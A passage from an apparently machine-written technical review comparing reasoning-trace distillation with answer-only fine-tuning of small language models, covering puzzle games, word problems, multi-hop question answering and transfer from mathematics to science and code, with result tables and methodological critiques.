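| Moves renamed as mixed symbols | 0 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Larger grid | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Two boxes | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Larger grid and two boxes | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
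| **Card game**, as in training | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Face cards count as 5 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Face cards count as 11 to 13 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Card values from 14 to 19 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Five cards | 0 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Renaming the moves cut the answer-only student's success rate from 0.98 to zero. Lin and colleagues suspected that the student could still solve the puzzle but had learned to ignore the instructions, because they were identical in every training example. To test this, they gave it the new names but scored its moves by the old ones, and its success rate rose to 0.93. The Llama student showed the same pattern in both games, so the explanation covers three of the four cases. The exception is Qwen in the card game, which kept some ability to follow a new rule (0.23) and scored only 0.01 under the old one.

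The remedy was to vary the training prompts so that the model needed the instructions to answer correctly. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues named the four moves with random words and defined them in the prompt. For the card game, they trained on several rules, such as counting all face cards as 8, or counting jacks as 7, queens as 8 and kings as 9. With training on final answers alone, this variation raised Qwen's success rate with renamed moves from zero to between 0.84 and 0.92, and Llama's to between 0.85 and 0.91.

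Training on traces alone was a less reliable way to prepare a student for renamed moves. The Qwen trace student scored 0.80 when digits replaced the names of the moves but only 0.22 with mixed symbols, and Llama scored between 0.21 and 0.43 across the three sets of new names. A student that writes out its steps can restate the new rule, but training in which the rule never changes doesn't require it to. In the card game, the trace student outscored the varied-prompt student even when face cards counted as 5, though much of that lead reflects greater skill at the game. The trace student kept 95% of its score under the training rule, and the varied-prompt student kept 91%.

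Lin and colleagues also tried a penalty that kept the student's parameters close to those of the base model. With the strongest penalty, Llama scored between 0.48 and 0.67 when the moves were renamed, compared with zero after ordinary answer-only training. But its success on the training version of Sokoban dropped to 0.77, from 0.92 in a comparable run without the penalty. Limiting how far the student can change protects its ability to follow instructions but makes it learn the task less well, a drawback that varied prompts mostly avoided.

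### Harder puzzles and larger numbers

Varying the prompts barely helped with harder problems when the model trained only on final answers. Qwen's success rate on card values from 14 to 19 stayed at 0.03, and its scores fell on all three harder versions of Sokoban. Training on reasoning traces raised its success rate on the larger card values from 0.02 to 0.80, and Llama improved similarly. A student that learns to try combinations and check each result can use the same procedure on larger values, but training on finished formulas gives it no practice in that search.

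In this test, the unfamiliar numbers were harder for answer-only students to overcome than the new rule, and would have made them fail even if they had followed it. Varying the training prompts fixed the failure when the new face-card values stayed within the familiar range, but success was only 0.07 when face cards were worth 11 to 13, the rule that Chu and colleagues used. Training on traces raised success with those values to 0.86 without any variation in the prompt.

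Training on traces helped less when the problems required a larger search. A fifth card greatly increases the number of possible formulas, and the Qwen and Llama students trained on traces solved only 26% and 18% of five-card problems, respectively. Both scores are well above the near-zero baseline, but most of the skill the students showed with four cards did not carry over.

On the larger Sokoban grid with one box, Qwen did better with bare answers (0.64) than with traces (0.53), while Llama scored 0.53 with answers and 0.60 with traces. A bigger grid may need longer walks but not much more planning, so a rule that picks the next move directly could work well. Qwen's difference may also be partly noise. In a shorter answer-only run, with 5 passes over the data instead of 15, it scored 0.56 on the same test. Traces combined with varied prompts scored 0.74, the best of the four.

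Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on each task by reinforcement learning, then sampled 16 responses to each question and kept the correct ones as traces. This teacher was unusual because it was about the same size as the student and had already been trained on the exact task. A general-purpose teacher might write less suitable steps. Because each question could yield up to 16 traces, the trace students may also have had many more training examples than the answer-only students.

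The reported scores for each method come from the checkpoint with the best average score on the tests themselves. This inflates every method's scores somewhat compared with fresh problems and makes small differences hard to trust, but it could hardly produce a gap as large as 0.02 versus 0.80.

Students trained with both traces and varied prompts matched or beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test, so the failures that Chu and colleagues saw do not show a general limit of supervised fine-tuning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that imitating mathematical traces transferred beyond mathematics as well as reinforcement learning did, or better, once the two methods had comparable amounts of data and the traces came from a suitable mix of models.

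### Which remedy fits which shift

Varied prompts help with changes in instructions, such as new names for the moves or new values for familiar cards. They work even when the training data contains only final answers, so they are an easy fix when the student can already do the task but ignores part of the question. Traces help when the task requires more steps or involves unfamiliar quantities, because the student then needs a procedure it can repeat. A student that will face both kinds of change needs both varied prompts and traces. A developer who tests only on reworded problems could easily credit traces with an effect that varied prompts would produce with less effort.

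Neither remedy ensures that a student can combine familiar operations in a new way. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, models learned from reasoning traces to apply two operations to short strings of letters. One replaced each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other shifted the whole string by one position. Training covered three of the four two-step sequences, leaving out the one that shifted the string twice. The models made no errors on the sequences they had practised but got the missing one completely right only 0.01% of the time. They wrote the intermediate step correctly and then gave the wrong final answer.

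That experiment had no answer-only students, so it shows a limit of training on traces but not whether training on answers alone would do better. The letter models had only three sequences to learn from and no solved examples in the prompt, which may explain why Abedsoltan's group got near-perfect results on new parity tasks while these models struggled. Adding examples of the missing sequence to the training data, at a share of about 0.015%, was generally enough for the letter models to learn it quickly.

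## New test sets for the same skill

Questions from another dataset may differ from the training questions in wording, difficulty, subject and answer format at once, so a change in score is harder to explain than with generated puzzles. But these tests are closer to real distillation, because a large general-purpose model usually writes the reasoning steps. They cover word problems, commonsense questions and questions about supplied documents, and their results often conflict.

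### The first distillation studies

In December 2022, two groups reported that small models could learn from the written reasoning steps of large ones. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) trained T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on reasoning steps from Google's PaLM. The trained model solved 22.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 8.1% for the baseline. The paper's text describes the baseline as fine-tuned on the original targets, but a table caption describes it as not fine-tuned, so the benefit over training on final answers alone is uncertain.

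Their only tests on unfamiliar data used longer versions of two symbolic tasks. In one, the model must say whether a coin still shows heads after a series of people have each flipped it or left it alone. After training on series of two, the trace student scored 86.7% on series of three and the baseline 13.1%, but on series of four the baseline scored slightly higher, 73.8% against 70.5%. The question has only two possible answers, so 13.1% is far worse than guessing and suggests the baseline learned a rule that fails consistently at that length but could be right by luck at another. In the other task, joining the last letters of several words, both students scored zero on longer lists.

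In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) compared training on reasoning steps with training on final answers alone on 12 tasks, with training and test questions from the same task. Their largest student, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, did better with reasoning steps on seven tasks and with final answers alone on five. Reasoning steps helped most when the student had to keep track of intermediate results, as in working out dates (60.4% accuracy against 14.4%). Training on final answers alone worked better on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (76.2% against 56.8%), and on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions depend on specific facts (65.2% against 55.0%).

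Magister and colleagues got a similar result on StrategyQA, where T5 XXL scored 67.2% after training on PaLM's traces and 63.8% after training on GPT-3's, below the baseline's 68.1%. Training on traces can therefore do worse than training on answers for some kinds of question, even without a shift between training and test data. A similar loss on a new test set may have more to do with the kind of question than with poor transfer.

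Among early studies, *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) has the clearest comparison on unseen data between students trained on reasoning traces and students trained on answers alone. The students had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the trace students usually learned from 30 GPT-3 traces per question. In one experiment, the students classified film reviews as positive or negative. On ordinary test reviews, the answer-only student scored 96.1% and the trace student 95.5%. The students were also tested on a contrast set, in which people had made small edits to the test reviews that usually reversed the correct label. There the answer-only student scored 81.6% and the trace student 92.0%.

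This result fits the argument that training on traces discourages shortcuts. A student that has learned to count words of praise will often miss a small edit that turns the praise into a complaint. But the edited reviews otherwise closely resembled the training data, so the shift was narrow.

Their other transfer test is much weaker evidence. They trained students on commonsense and logical-inference questions, then tested them on a different collection of film-review sentences with a few solved examples in the prompt. The trace student scored 79.6%. The answer-only student scored effectively zero because its answers were not among the allowed labels. Always answering "positive" would have been right about half the time, so the zero reflects a failure to adopt the new answer format and is almost no evidence of how well the student could judge a review.

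Li, Hessel and colleagues also found an advantage for traces on CommonsenseQA itself (67.0% against 63.0%), the opposite of what Ho and colleagues found. The quality of the teaching may partly explain the difference. Ho's group told its GPT-3 teacher to think step by step, and it got 61.8% of these questions right. The later study used a different version of GPT-3 with hand-written examples in its prompt, and that teacher got 77.6%. Both groups discarded traces with wrong answers, so the weaker teacher also left the students trained on its traces with fewer questions.

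Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, tested transfer between sets of word problems. They trained four student models, with 250 million to 11 billion parameters, on GSM8K and tested them on three other arithmetic collections. Scores rose in 11 of the 12 cases. For example, the 3-billion-parameter student went from 24.0% to 42.3% on MultiArith. In the remaining case, the largest student lost 4.1 points on SVAMP.

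The same training made the student much worse at other tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks ranging from logic to film recommendations, the 3-billion-parameter student fell from 39.9% to 3.2% when it answered directly, and from 35.8% to zero when it wrote reasoning steps first. All these comparisons are with the student before training. Fu and colleagues did not train a student on answers alone, and their training mixture included some bare-answer targets, so the experiment cannot show whether training on answers alone would have transferred less well or harmed other skills less.

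### Bare answers ahead on four unseen test sets

In *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2024) reported the clearest result against training on traces. They trained a LLaMA2-7B student on BIG-Bench Hard with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the teacher, and kept only traces that ended in the correct answer. For answer-only training, the target was just the answer, usually the letter of an option.

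The unseen tests were 61 other tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection (BB-sub), a set of exam questions called AGIEval, and two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Some of these are closer to new fields than to new tests of the same skill, but the source task is so varied that it is hard to separate the two. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| LLaMA2-7B | Source task | BB-sub | AGIEval | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
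|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, solved examples in prompt | 15.1 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
| Bare answers | 51.5 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 71.6 | 53.7 |
| Traces | 54.2 | 28.7 | 21.6 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Traces with two-step loss | 59.4 | 37.0 | 28.3 | 70.6 | 52.7 |

Students trained on traces scored 2.7 points higher on the source task but 4.5 to 12.0 points lower on the unseen sets. Dai and colleagues blame accidental links between the wording of questions and answers. In their example, the question is why someone took a swimsuit to a ski resort, and a student can pick the correct option, "To swim in a heated pool", just by matching "swim" with "swimsuit". They argue that a student trained on the trace and answer together learns such links and picks an answer as soon as it has read the question. It then writes steps that lead to that answer, which is often wrong on unfamiliar questions.

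Their remedy splits the training into two parts. In one, the student gets the question and learns to write the trace. In the other, it gets the question, the teacher's trace and the words "Therefore, the answer is", and learns to supply the answer. With q for the question, r for the trace and a for the answer, the combined loss is

−(1 − α) log P(r | q) − α log P(a | r, q)

where α sets the weight of the answer. At test time, the student also works in two stages, writing the trace first and then completing the sentence that gives the answer. With α at 0.3, average accuracy on the four unseen sets rose from 38.8% to 47.2%, about level with the 47.4% from bare answers. On the source task, the two-step student was 7.9 points ahead of the answer-only student.

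The remedy helps, but the explanation for it is weak. Ordinary trace distillation minimises the same two terms as the two-step loss, with different weights, and neither term trains the student to answer without a trace. The two-step loss therefore can't help by removing such training. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the two losses are nearly the same apart from the weights and the treatment of linking phrases. Yet when they computed the two-step objective in a single pass over each example, results were worse on all five datasets, so the weights are probably not the whole explanation. The second stage at test time may help because it makes the student commit to an answer.

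Dai and colleagues tested their diagnosis by making students answer immediately and comparing those answers with the ones they reached through written steps. On BB-sub, the ordinary trace student's written steps led to the right answer 47.5% of the time when its immediate answer was right, and 20.3% of the time when its immediate answer was wrong. For the two-step student, the figures were 57.4% and 26.7%. Dai and colleagues take this as confirmation, because the two-step student kept more of its right first answers and corrected more of its wrong ones.

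But any improvement in accuracy could raise both figures. The difference between them grew from 27.2 points to 30.7, and it also grew on the other three unseen sets. It should have shrunk if the two-step loss had made the reasoning less dependent on the first guess.

### Other reasons why traces may have lost

The test format probably favoured the student trained on answers alone. All four unseen sets are multiple-choice, as are most of the training tasks, so this student had practised the kind of response the tests required. Before training, the student scored 18.2% on ARC-Easy without examples in the prompt, worse than guessing among four options. After training on BIG-Bench Hard answers alone, it scored 71.6%. The logic puzzles and film recommendations in that training set can hardly have taught it that much school science, so most of the gain must come from learning to choose an option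 and use what it already knew.

On such questions, a written explanation gives the student more chances to go wrong. The trace student got 21.6% of the AGIEval questions right, slightly below the roughly 23% expected from guessing. Even when its immediate answer was right, its written reasoning reached the right answer only 30.6% of the time. This suggests that the steps were unreliable on unfamiliar material, whether or not a preset answer had influenced them.

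The traces may also have been poor teaching material. They were short explanations, without the checks and changes of method found in newer reasoning traces, and the student made 15 passes over a training set drawn from about 5,200 questions, according to the preprint by Dai and colleagues. A student that has memorised the wording of explanations has little to apply to a new subject. In two of the preprint's examples from the source task, the student's steps were almost identical to the teacher's but contained errors, although its final answers were correct.

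The preprint also states that the version of each student that scored best on the source task was chosen. Fu and colleagues measured the effect of choosing versions this way by selecting them on the other arithmetic sets instead of on GSM8K. Scores on those sets rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points, so the choice of version is unlikely to explain gaps of 4.5 to 12 points.

The amount of training data could matter more. With worked examples in its prompt, the teacher got 73.1% of the source test questions right. If the answer-only student also trained on the questions the teacher got wrong, it had over a third more examples than the trace student.

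Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer students, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the two-step loss again beat ordinary trace training on all four unseen sets. On ARC-Easy, it raised LLaMA3-8B's score from 69.8% to 87.2%. LLaMA2-7B's age alone therefore does not explain why it did poorly after ordinary trace training. But Dai and colleagues did not train the newer students on bare answers, so the main result, that answers transfer better than ordinary traces, rests on one student and one source task.

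They also tested an earlier method by Hsieh and colleagues (2023), which trains the student to write an explanation and to give an answer as separate tasks. With this method, LLaMA2-7B averaged 43.4% on the unseen sets, between its scores when trained on ordinary traces and on answers alone. But it scored only 42.4% on the source task, tied for the lowest among the trained students.

### Questions that come with their evidence

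Li, Shi and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in October 2026, using questions that require the student to combine facts from several supplied paragraphs. Their main student was Qwen3-8B, trained on MuSiQue, and the answer-only targets were usually short phrases. Scores for MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and HotpotQA are the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer. The score for QuALITY, which is multiple-choice, is accuracy.

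| Training on MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Bare answers | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Student's own traces, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| Teacher's traces, chosen to suit the student | 54.6 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| Repaired and selected traces | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

Training on bare answers raised the student's score on the source task by 22 points but lowered its score on 2Wiki. Training on the student's own traces raised the source score much less and barely changed its 2Wiki score. For three other students, bare answers also did better than unedited traces on MuSiQue but worse on 2Wiki. The larger of two Gemma students fell from 64.3% to 44.9% on 2Wiki after training on bare answers, but scored 64.4% after training on unedited traces.

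The untrained student wrote the unedited traces itself, so training on them is not distillation in the usual sense. Li and colleagues kept only traces with correct answers, which limited this student's training to the 1,466 questions it could already solve. That probably explains why it learned less about the source task.

The fourth row of the table is closer to ordinary trace distillation. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, answered each question in up to six styles, and the training set included the trace that the untrained student predicted best. With this and two other ways of choosing among the traces, students scored between 53.9% and 56.8% on MuSiQue, about the same as students trained on bare answers. On 2Wiki they scored between 60.0% and 63.0%, at least 12 points higher than the bare-answer students. They trained on 2,477 questions, while the bare-answer students trained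 on 4,000, so extra questions cannot explain the higher 2Wiki scores.

### How the repair method works

The method that gave the best results, which Li and colleagues call ReDiST, starts from the student's own attempts and changes them only where that seems to help this particular student. Suppose a question asks where the director of a certain film was born, and the supplied paragraphs also describe a second film by someone else. The method then works as follows:

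1. The student writes four drafts, each with a trace and an answer. A frozen copy of the student, called the reader, gets the question, the paragraphs and each trace, and the program records the probability it gives to the correct answer. The draft with the highest probability goes forward, with preference for drafts that reached the correct answer.

2. If the chosen draft was correct, a larger model (Qwen3-14B for the Qwen students) writes four revisions. Its instructions are to keep the supported steps, remove irrelevant ones and name the people or things that connect the facts, such as the director in this example. It does not get the correct answer as a separate hint.

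3. If the draft was wrong, perhaps because it used the director of the other film, the larger model also gets the correct answer and writes four repairs. It has to derive that answer from the paragraphs, without inventing facts to justify it.

4. The reader tries to answer the question with the help of each candidate, including the original draft. Among the candidates that lead it to the correct answer, the method picks the one that makes this answer most probable. If none does, it keeps a draft that was already correct or, failing that, trains on the bare answer.

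5. In training, each repaired example appears four times and every other example once.

The final loss gives the answer extra weight:

L = 0.85 × (average loss over the whole target) + 0.15 × (average loss over the answer)

For a 96-token trace and a 4-token answer, this raises the answer's share of the total weight from 4% to about 18%.

On MuSiQue, the method produced 1,813 revised drafts, 253 unchanged ones and 1,004 repairs, and fell back on bare answers for 621 questions. Because the repairs were repeated, they made up about 60% of the training mixture. The larger model changed about 1% of the tokens in correct drafts on average, compared with 30% in the repairs.

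The reader's test mainly keeps out traces that mislead this student. A trace with a faulty step can still pass, because the reader also has the question and the paragraphs and might find the answer anyway.

### Matched comparisons and complete recipes

The rows in the table compare complete training recipes. The runs used the same starting student, pool of questions and number of updates, but they kept different numbers of questions from the pool, so they repeated them at different rates. In 500 updates of 16 examples, the answer-only student saw each question about twice, and the student trained on unedited traces saw each of its questions about five times.

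In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed much of the difference in training questions. They trained a student on its best draft for nearly every question, including drafts that had reached a wrong answer, and attached the correct answer to each. No larger model edited these traces. The student scored 55.2% on MuSiQue and 57.7% on 2Wiki, compared with 42.6% and 52.1% when it trained only on questions it had already solved. The missing questions therefore probably caused much of the weakness of unedited traces on the source task. This student also nearly matched the answer-only student on MuSiQue and scored nearly 10 points higher on 2Wiki, although the two runs still differed in how they repeated examples.

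The best-matched experiments changed only which tokens counted towards the loss. The questions, repaired traces, repetition and training settings all stayed the same.

| Tokens that count towards the loss | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer, extra weight on answer | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |
| Trace and answer, equal weight per token | 59.2 | 65.2 | 63.0 |
| Answer only, with the trace still in the text before it | 57.3 | 41.7 | 48.0 |
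| Trace only | 40.4 | 47.8 | 44.3 |

Training the student to write the steps as well as the answer added about one point on MuSiQue, the source task, and 27 on 2Wiki. Testing on MuSiQue alone would have missed most of this gain. The student in the third row was trained to answer after a good trace but not to write one, and it had to rely on its own traces in the test, so its result doesn't show how answer-only distillation would perform. Measuring how much the traces teach would require a run that removed them and kept the rest of the repair recipe, and there was no such run.

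In another variant, the larger model wrote new traces without being shown the student's drafts, and the 2Wiki score fell from 68.6% to 48.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that starting from the student's draft matters greatly for transfer. But the teacher's traces in the earlier table did not start from the student's drafts either, and they gave 60.0%. One difference is that the model writing the new traces had the correct answer in advance for questions the student had failed, so it may have justified that answer without showing how to find it.

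Without the repairs but with the revisions, the method scored 62.6% on 2Wiki, 6.0 points below the full version. Removing the revisions as well lowered the score by another 4.9 points, a surprisingly large effect for edits to about 1% of the tokens. Some of these differences may be noise.

The 68.6% is also the highest 2Wiki score among the seven rewriting models and six answer weights that Li and colleagues tried. The other choices gave between 57.9% and 67.0%. All of these scores are well above the 47.9% from answer-only training, so that advantage looks secure. The 5.3-point lead over the closest rival method, which also rewrites the student's drafts, looks less secure.

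### When the source and test sets change places

Ordinary traces had a much less consistent advantage in the opposite direction. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2Wiki and tested it on MuSiQue, it scored 48.2% after training on bare answers, 38.7% after training on its own unedited traces, and between 44.9% and 46.9% after training on the teacher's traces. Bare answers gave higher scores than unedited traces for three of the four students. They also gave higher scores than the teacher's traces for both Qwen students, in one case by a fraction of a point, but lower scores for both Gemma students. Only the repaired traces gave higher scores than bare answers for all four students in both directions.

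The difference may come from how well the student could already reason about each test before training. Qwen3-8B started at 51.6% on 2Wiki, so it may have lost a working method when answer-only training taught it to stop writing steps. On MuSiQue it started at 34.2%, so losing the steps may have hurt it less, and practice at finding and phrasing the answer may have helped it more.

The untrained Qwen students' scores may also be too low. Their prompt let them reply that a question was unanswerable, which always counted as wrong, and training on real answers probably made them do so less often. The Gemma prompts had no such option, yet answer-only training on MuSiQue still lowered both Gemma students' scores on 2Wiki, so the option cannot explain the losses.

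Students trained only on answers do not always do better on multiple-choice tests. After training on MuSiQue, the answer-only Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on QuALITY, while the Qwen3-8B students trained on reasoning traces stayed close to their original score. Training on 2Wiki had a similar effect. These answer-only students had been trained to write short phrases, whereas those in the study by Dai and colleagues had been trained on multiple-choice questions. Answer-only training may therefore transfer better when the new test has the same format as the training questions.

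Where the facts come from probably also matters. ARC questions mostly test whether the student already knows a fact, as do many in CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, where training on answers alone often worked better even without a shift. MuSiQue and 2Wiki supply the facts, and the hard part is connecting them, which the traces demonstrate. But the two studies also differ in their students, teachers and training length, and neither varied the form of the answer separately from the source of the facts.

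## From mathematics to science, code and general tasks

When a student model trained only on mathematics is tested on chemistry or programming, the subject is new, the questions may depend on facts that never came up in training, and the answer may be a working program instead of a number. Ren and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of this kind, training the same models on the same mathematics questions with and without the teacher's long trace.

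### The same questions with and without the trace

The training set contained 20,480 questions. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, answered each one several times in its thinking mode, and Ren and colleagues kept one response with a correct final answer. Each response had a long exploratory trace, then a step-by-step summary and the answer. One copy of the student trained on the full responses. Another trained on only the summary and the answer, which together still formed a worked solution. Both copies made eight passes over the questions, or 640 updates, with the same batch size and learning rate.

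MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems similar to the training questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench has 511 programming problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with up to ten options each. IFEval checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, such as a length limit. All scores in the table are percentages.

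| Student and training | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B**, untrained | 77.8 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Worked solutions | 82.4 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Long traces | 95.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| **Qwen3-8B**, untrained | 76.8 | 39.7 | 29.1 | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| Worked solutions | 77.4 | 45.1 | 31.8 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
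| Long traces | 90.1 | 48.5 | 31.0 | 69.5 | 56.6 |
| **InternLM2.5-20B**, untrained | 53.7 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 34.3 | 51.1 |
| Worked solutions | 57.9 | 35.7 | 17.9 | 48.3 | 52.6 |
| Long traces | 80.3 | 41.4 | 26.0 | 61.5 | 46.9 |

For Qwen3-14B, training on traces raised scores more than training on final answers alone, by 15.0 points in science and 14.8 in programming, slightly above the 12.7-point advantage in mathematics. Both trained students beat the untrained model on all five tests, so the gap is not due to answer-only training lowering scores. The gap also seems too large to be noise, since the GPQA score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three runs of trace training with different random seeds.

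The results for Qwen3-8B on GPQA and LiveCodeBench are much weaker. On GPQA, the student trained on traces scored 3.4 points higher than the one trained on answers alone, a difference of about seven questions. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 0.8 points lower. On MMLU-Pro, however, traces helped the 8B student more than the 14B student, adding 8.6 points compared with 5.3.

The choice of teacher may explain part of the weakness. When Ren and colleagues replaced the traces with ones that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the same number of mathematics questions, the 8B student scored 55.0% on GPQA and 42.1% on LiveCodeBench. Its gain over the untrained model rose from 8.8 to 15.3 points on GPQA and from 1.9 to 13.0 on LiveCodeBench. They did not train a student on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, so the value of those traces is uncertain. The 14B student did slightly worse on GPQA with the new teacher (57.9%)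 and slightly better on LiveCodeBench (56.9%).

Training on code also transferred to science and mathematics. After training on 20,480 programming problems with traces from another model, QwQ-32B, the 14B student scored 62.5% on GPQA, about the same as after training on mathematics. It scored higher on LiveCodeBench (66.9%) and somewhat lower on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems (60.3% against 66.0%). After training with outcome reward on the original mathematics questions, also for 640 updates, the same model scored only 51.2% on GPQA and 44.0% on LiveCodeBench, although the two methods used different amounts of computation.

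### How much depends on the control

The control's training data still included worked solutions, so the 15-point difference on GPQA measures only what long exploration adds to a good explanation. Ren and colleagues did not train a student on final answers alone, and the conflicting results on new test sets make it risky to guess how such a student would have done.

The apparent benefit of the trace depends heavily on the choice of control. Another run in the same study used the same questions with human-written solutions, which were usually short and sometimes left out steps. After this training, Qwen3-14B scored 38.4% on GPQA, 20.4% on LiveCodeBench and 52.8% on IFEval, all below the untrained model. If this run had been the control, the trace would have appeared to add 34.7 points in programming instead of 14.8. Someone who trained only on the human solutions could have concluded that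 supervised fine-tuning on mathematics harms performance on everything else.

The human solutions differ from the teacher's summaries in style as well as completeness, so missing steps may not be the only cause. The teacher also wrote its summaries after a long search for the answer, which may have made them clearer. The student trained on these summaries would then have benefited indirectly from the search, even though they left it out.

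The two main runs used the same questions and number of updates, but not the same number of tokens. Targets with traces could be up to 16,384 tokens long, so the trace student had far more text to learn from. It also generated much longer responses in the tests. On GPQA, the 14B trace student averaged about 9,000 tokens per response, compared with about 1,700 for the worked-solution student. On LiveCodeBench, the averages were about 12,500 and 1,100. Some of the trace student's advantage may therefore come from the extra computation at test time.

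Longer output alone can't explain the advantage, though. Early in training, the same trace-trained student wrote more than twice as much on GPQA as it did at the end, but got less than half as many questions right.

### Getting worse before getting better

Ren and colleagues tested the 14B student repeatedly during training. In the table, the trace results are averages over three runs. The last column comes from the single worked-solution run, which has no result at 20 updates. One pass over the training set takes 80 updates.

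| Updates | GPQA, traces | Tokens per GPQA response, traces | LiveCodeBench, traces | IFEval, traces | GPQA, worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8 | 1,000 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 41.8 |
| 20 | 29.3 | 23,300 | 15.5 | 35.6 | – |
| 40 | 40.3 | 19,200 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 44.4 |
| 80 | 46.1 | 17,000 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 45.5 |
| 160 | 51.7 | 14,100 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 49.2 |
| 320 | 60.0 | 10,000 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 48.0 |
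| 640 | 63.4 | 9,000 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 48.3 |

(The untrained model's GPQA score is 41.8% here and 44.1% in the main results, a discrepancy that Ren and colleagues leave unexplained.)

After 20 updates, a quarter of the way through the first pass, the student had learned to write long responses but not to reach a conclusion. The tests cut responses off at 32,768 tokens, and the average length was 23,300, so many responses probably hit the limit before giving an answer. At 40 updates, the student tried to solve a geometry problem by deriving an equation it could not solve. It wrote several times that it was stuck, but never tried a simpler method and ran out of tokens. At 640 updates, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, solved it again by a second method, found that the results disagreed and corrected the mistake.

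How much the traces help depends heavily on when training stops. After one pass, the trace student led by 0.6 points on GPQA and trailed by 7.6 on IFEval. By the end of training, it led by 15.1 points on GPQA and trailed by 3.3 on IFEval. Stopping after one pass would have suggested that traces add little or nothing in science and make the student worse at following instructions. In a separate run, Ren and colleagues reproduced the weak transfer that Huan and colleagues had reported from short training, then showed that longer training changed the result.

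Longer training means more updates and more repetition of the same examples. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues fixed training at 640 updates of 32 examples each. They trained one student for a single pass over about 20,000 examples and another for eight passes over about 2,500.

| Training, 640 updates | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 20,000 examples | 48.0 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |
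| Eight passes over 2,500 examples | 61.7 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |

Repeating the teacher's traces helped. After 640 updates without repetition, the student trained on them still had a GPQA score close to that of the student trained on worked solutions. Since traces cost money to generate, a developer may do better to generate fewer and train on each one several times.

The original run made eight passes over all 20,000 examples and reached 63.3% on GPQA. It scored higher than the run with 2,500 examples, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that variety still helps. But the original run used batches of 256, so it processed eight times as many examples in the same number of updates, and the extra computation might explain its lead.

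Training can also go on too long. With the learning rate doubled and held constant over 16 passes, the LiveCodeBench score peaked at 51.3% and then fell to 30.9%, below the untrained model's score. With the original, gradually falling rate, 16 passes did not cause this drop, and the score ended at 58.0%.

The early drop also occurs in models other than Qwen. Granite-4.1-8B fell from 31.6% to 9.6% on GPQA after 20 updates and finished at 50.2%. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model also improved greatly by the end, but its scores changed less regularly during training.

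### Traces from an arithmetic game

Mathematics, science and programming share skills such as algebra and following a long argument. Ren and colleagues removed most of this overlap by training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, a player might try 25 + 7 + 3 = 35, see that it is too small, then find 25 + 7 × 3 = 46. The teacher's traces for 20,000 such puzzles contain many attempts, checks and changes of course, but no science or code and very little mathematics.

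The game traces still improved Qwen3-14B in other fields. Its score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA, from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench and from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME24. The student trained on worked solutions to 20,480 varied mathematics problems scored lower on all three, with 48.3%, 40.3% and 17.0%. Since the game cannot have taught Qwen3-14B competition mathematics, the traces more likely changed how it used mathematics it had already learned.

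In science and programming, however, the gains from Countdown were less than half as large as those from mathematical traces, so the content or difficulty of the training problems also mattered. The Countdown student scored 65.4% on MMLU-Pro, 3.7 points below the worked-solution student, and 61.3% on IFEval, slightly below the untrained model.

Training on the Countdown traces raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.7 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.9 points on GPQA. Training on worked solutions to mathematics problems led to a higher score in science, 45.1% against 41.6% with the Countdown traces.

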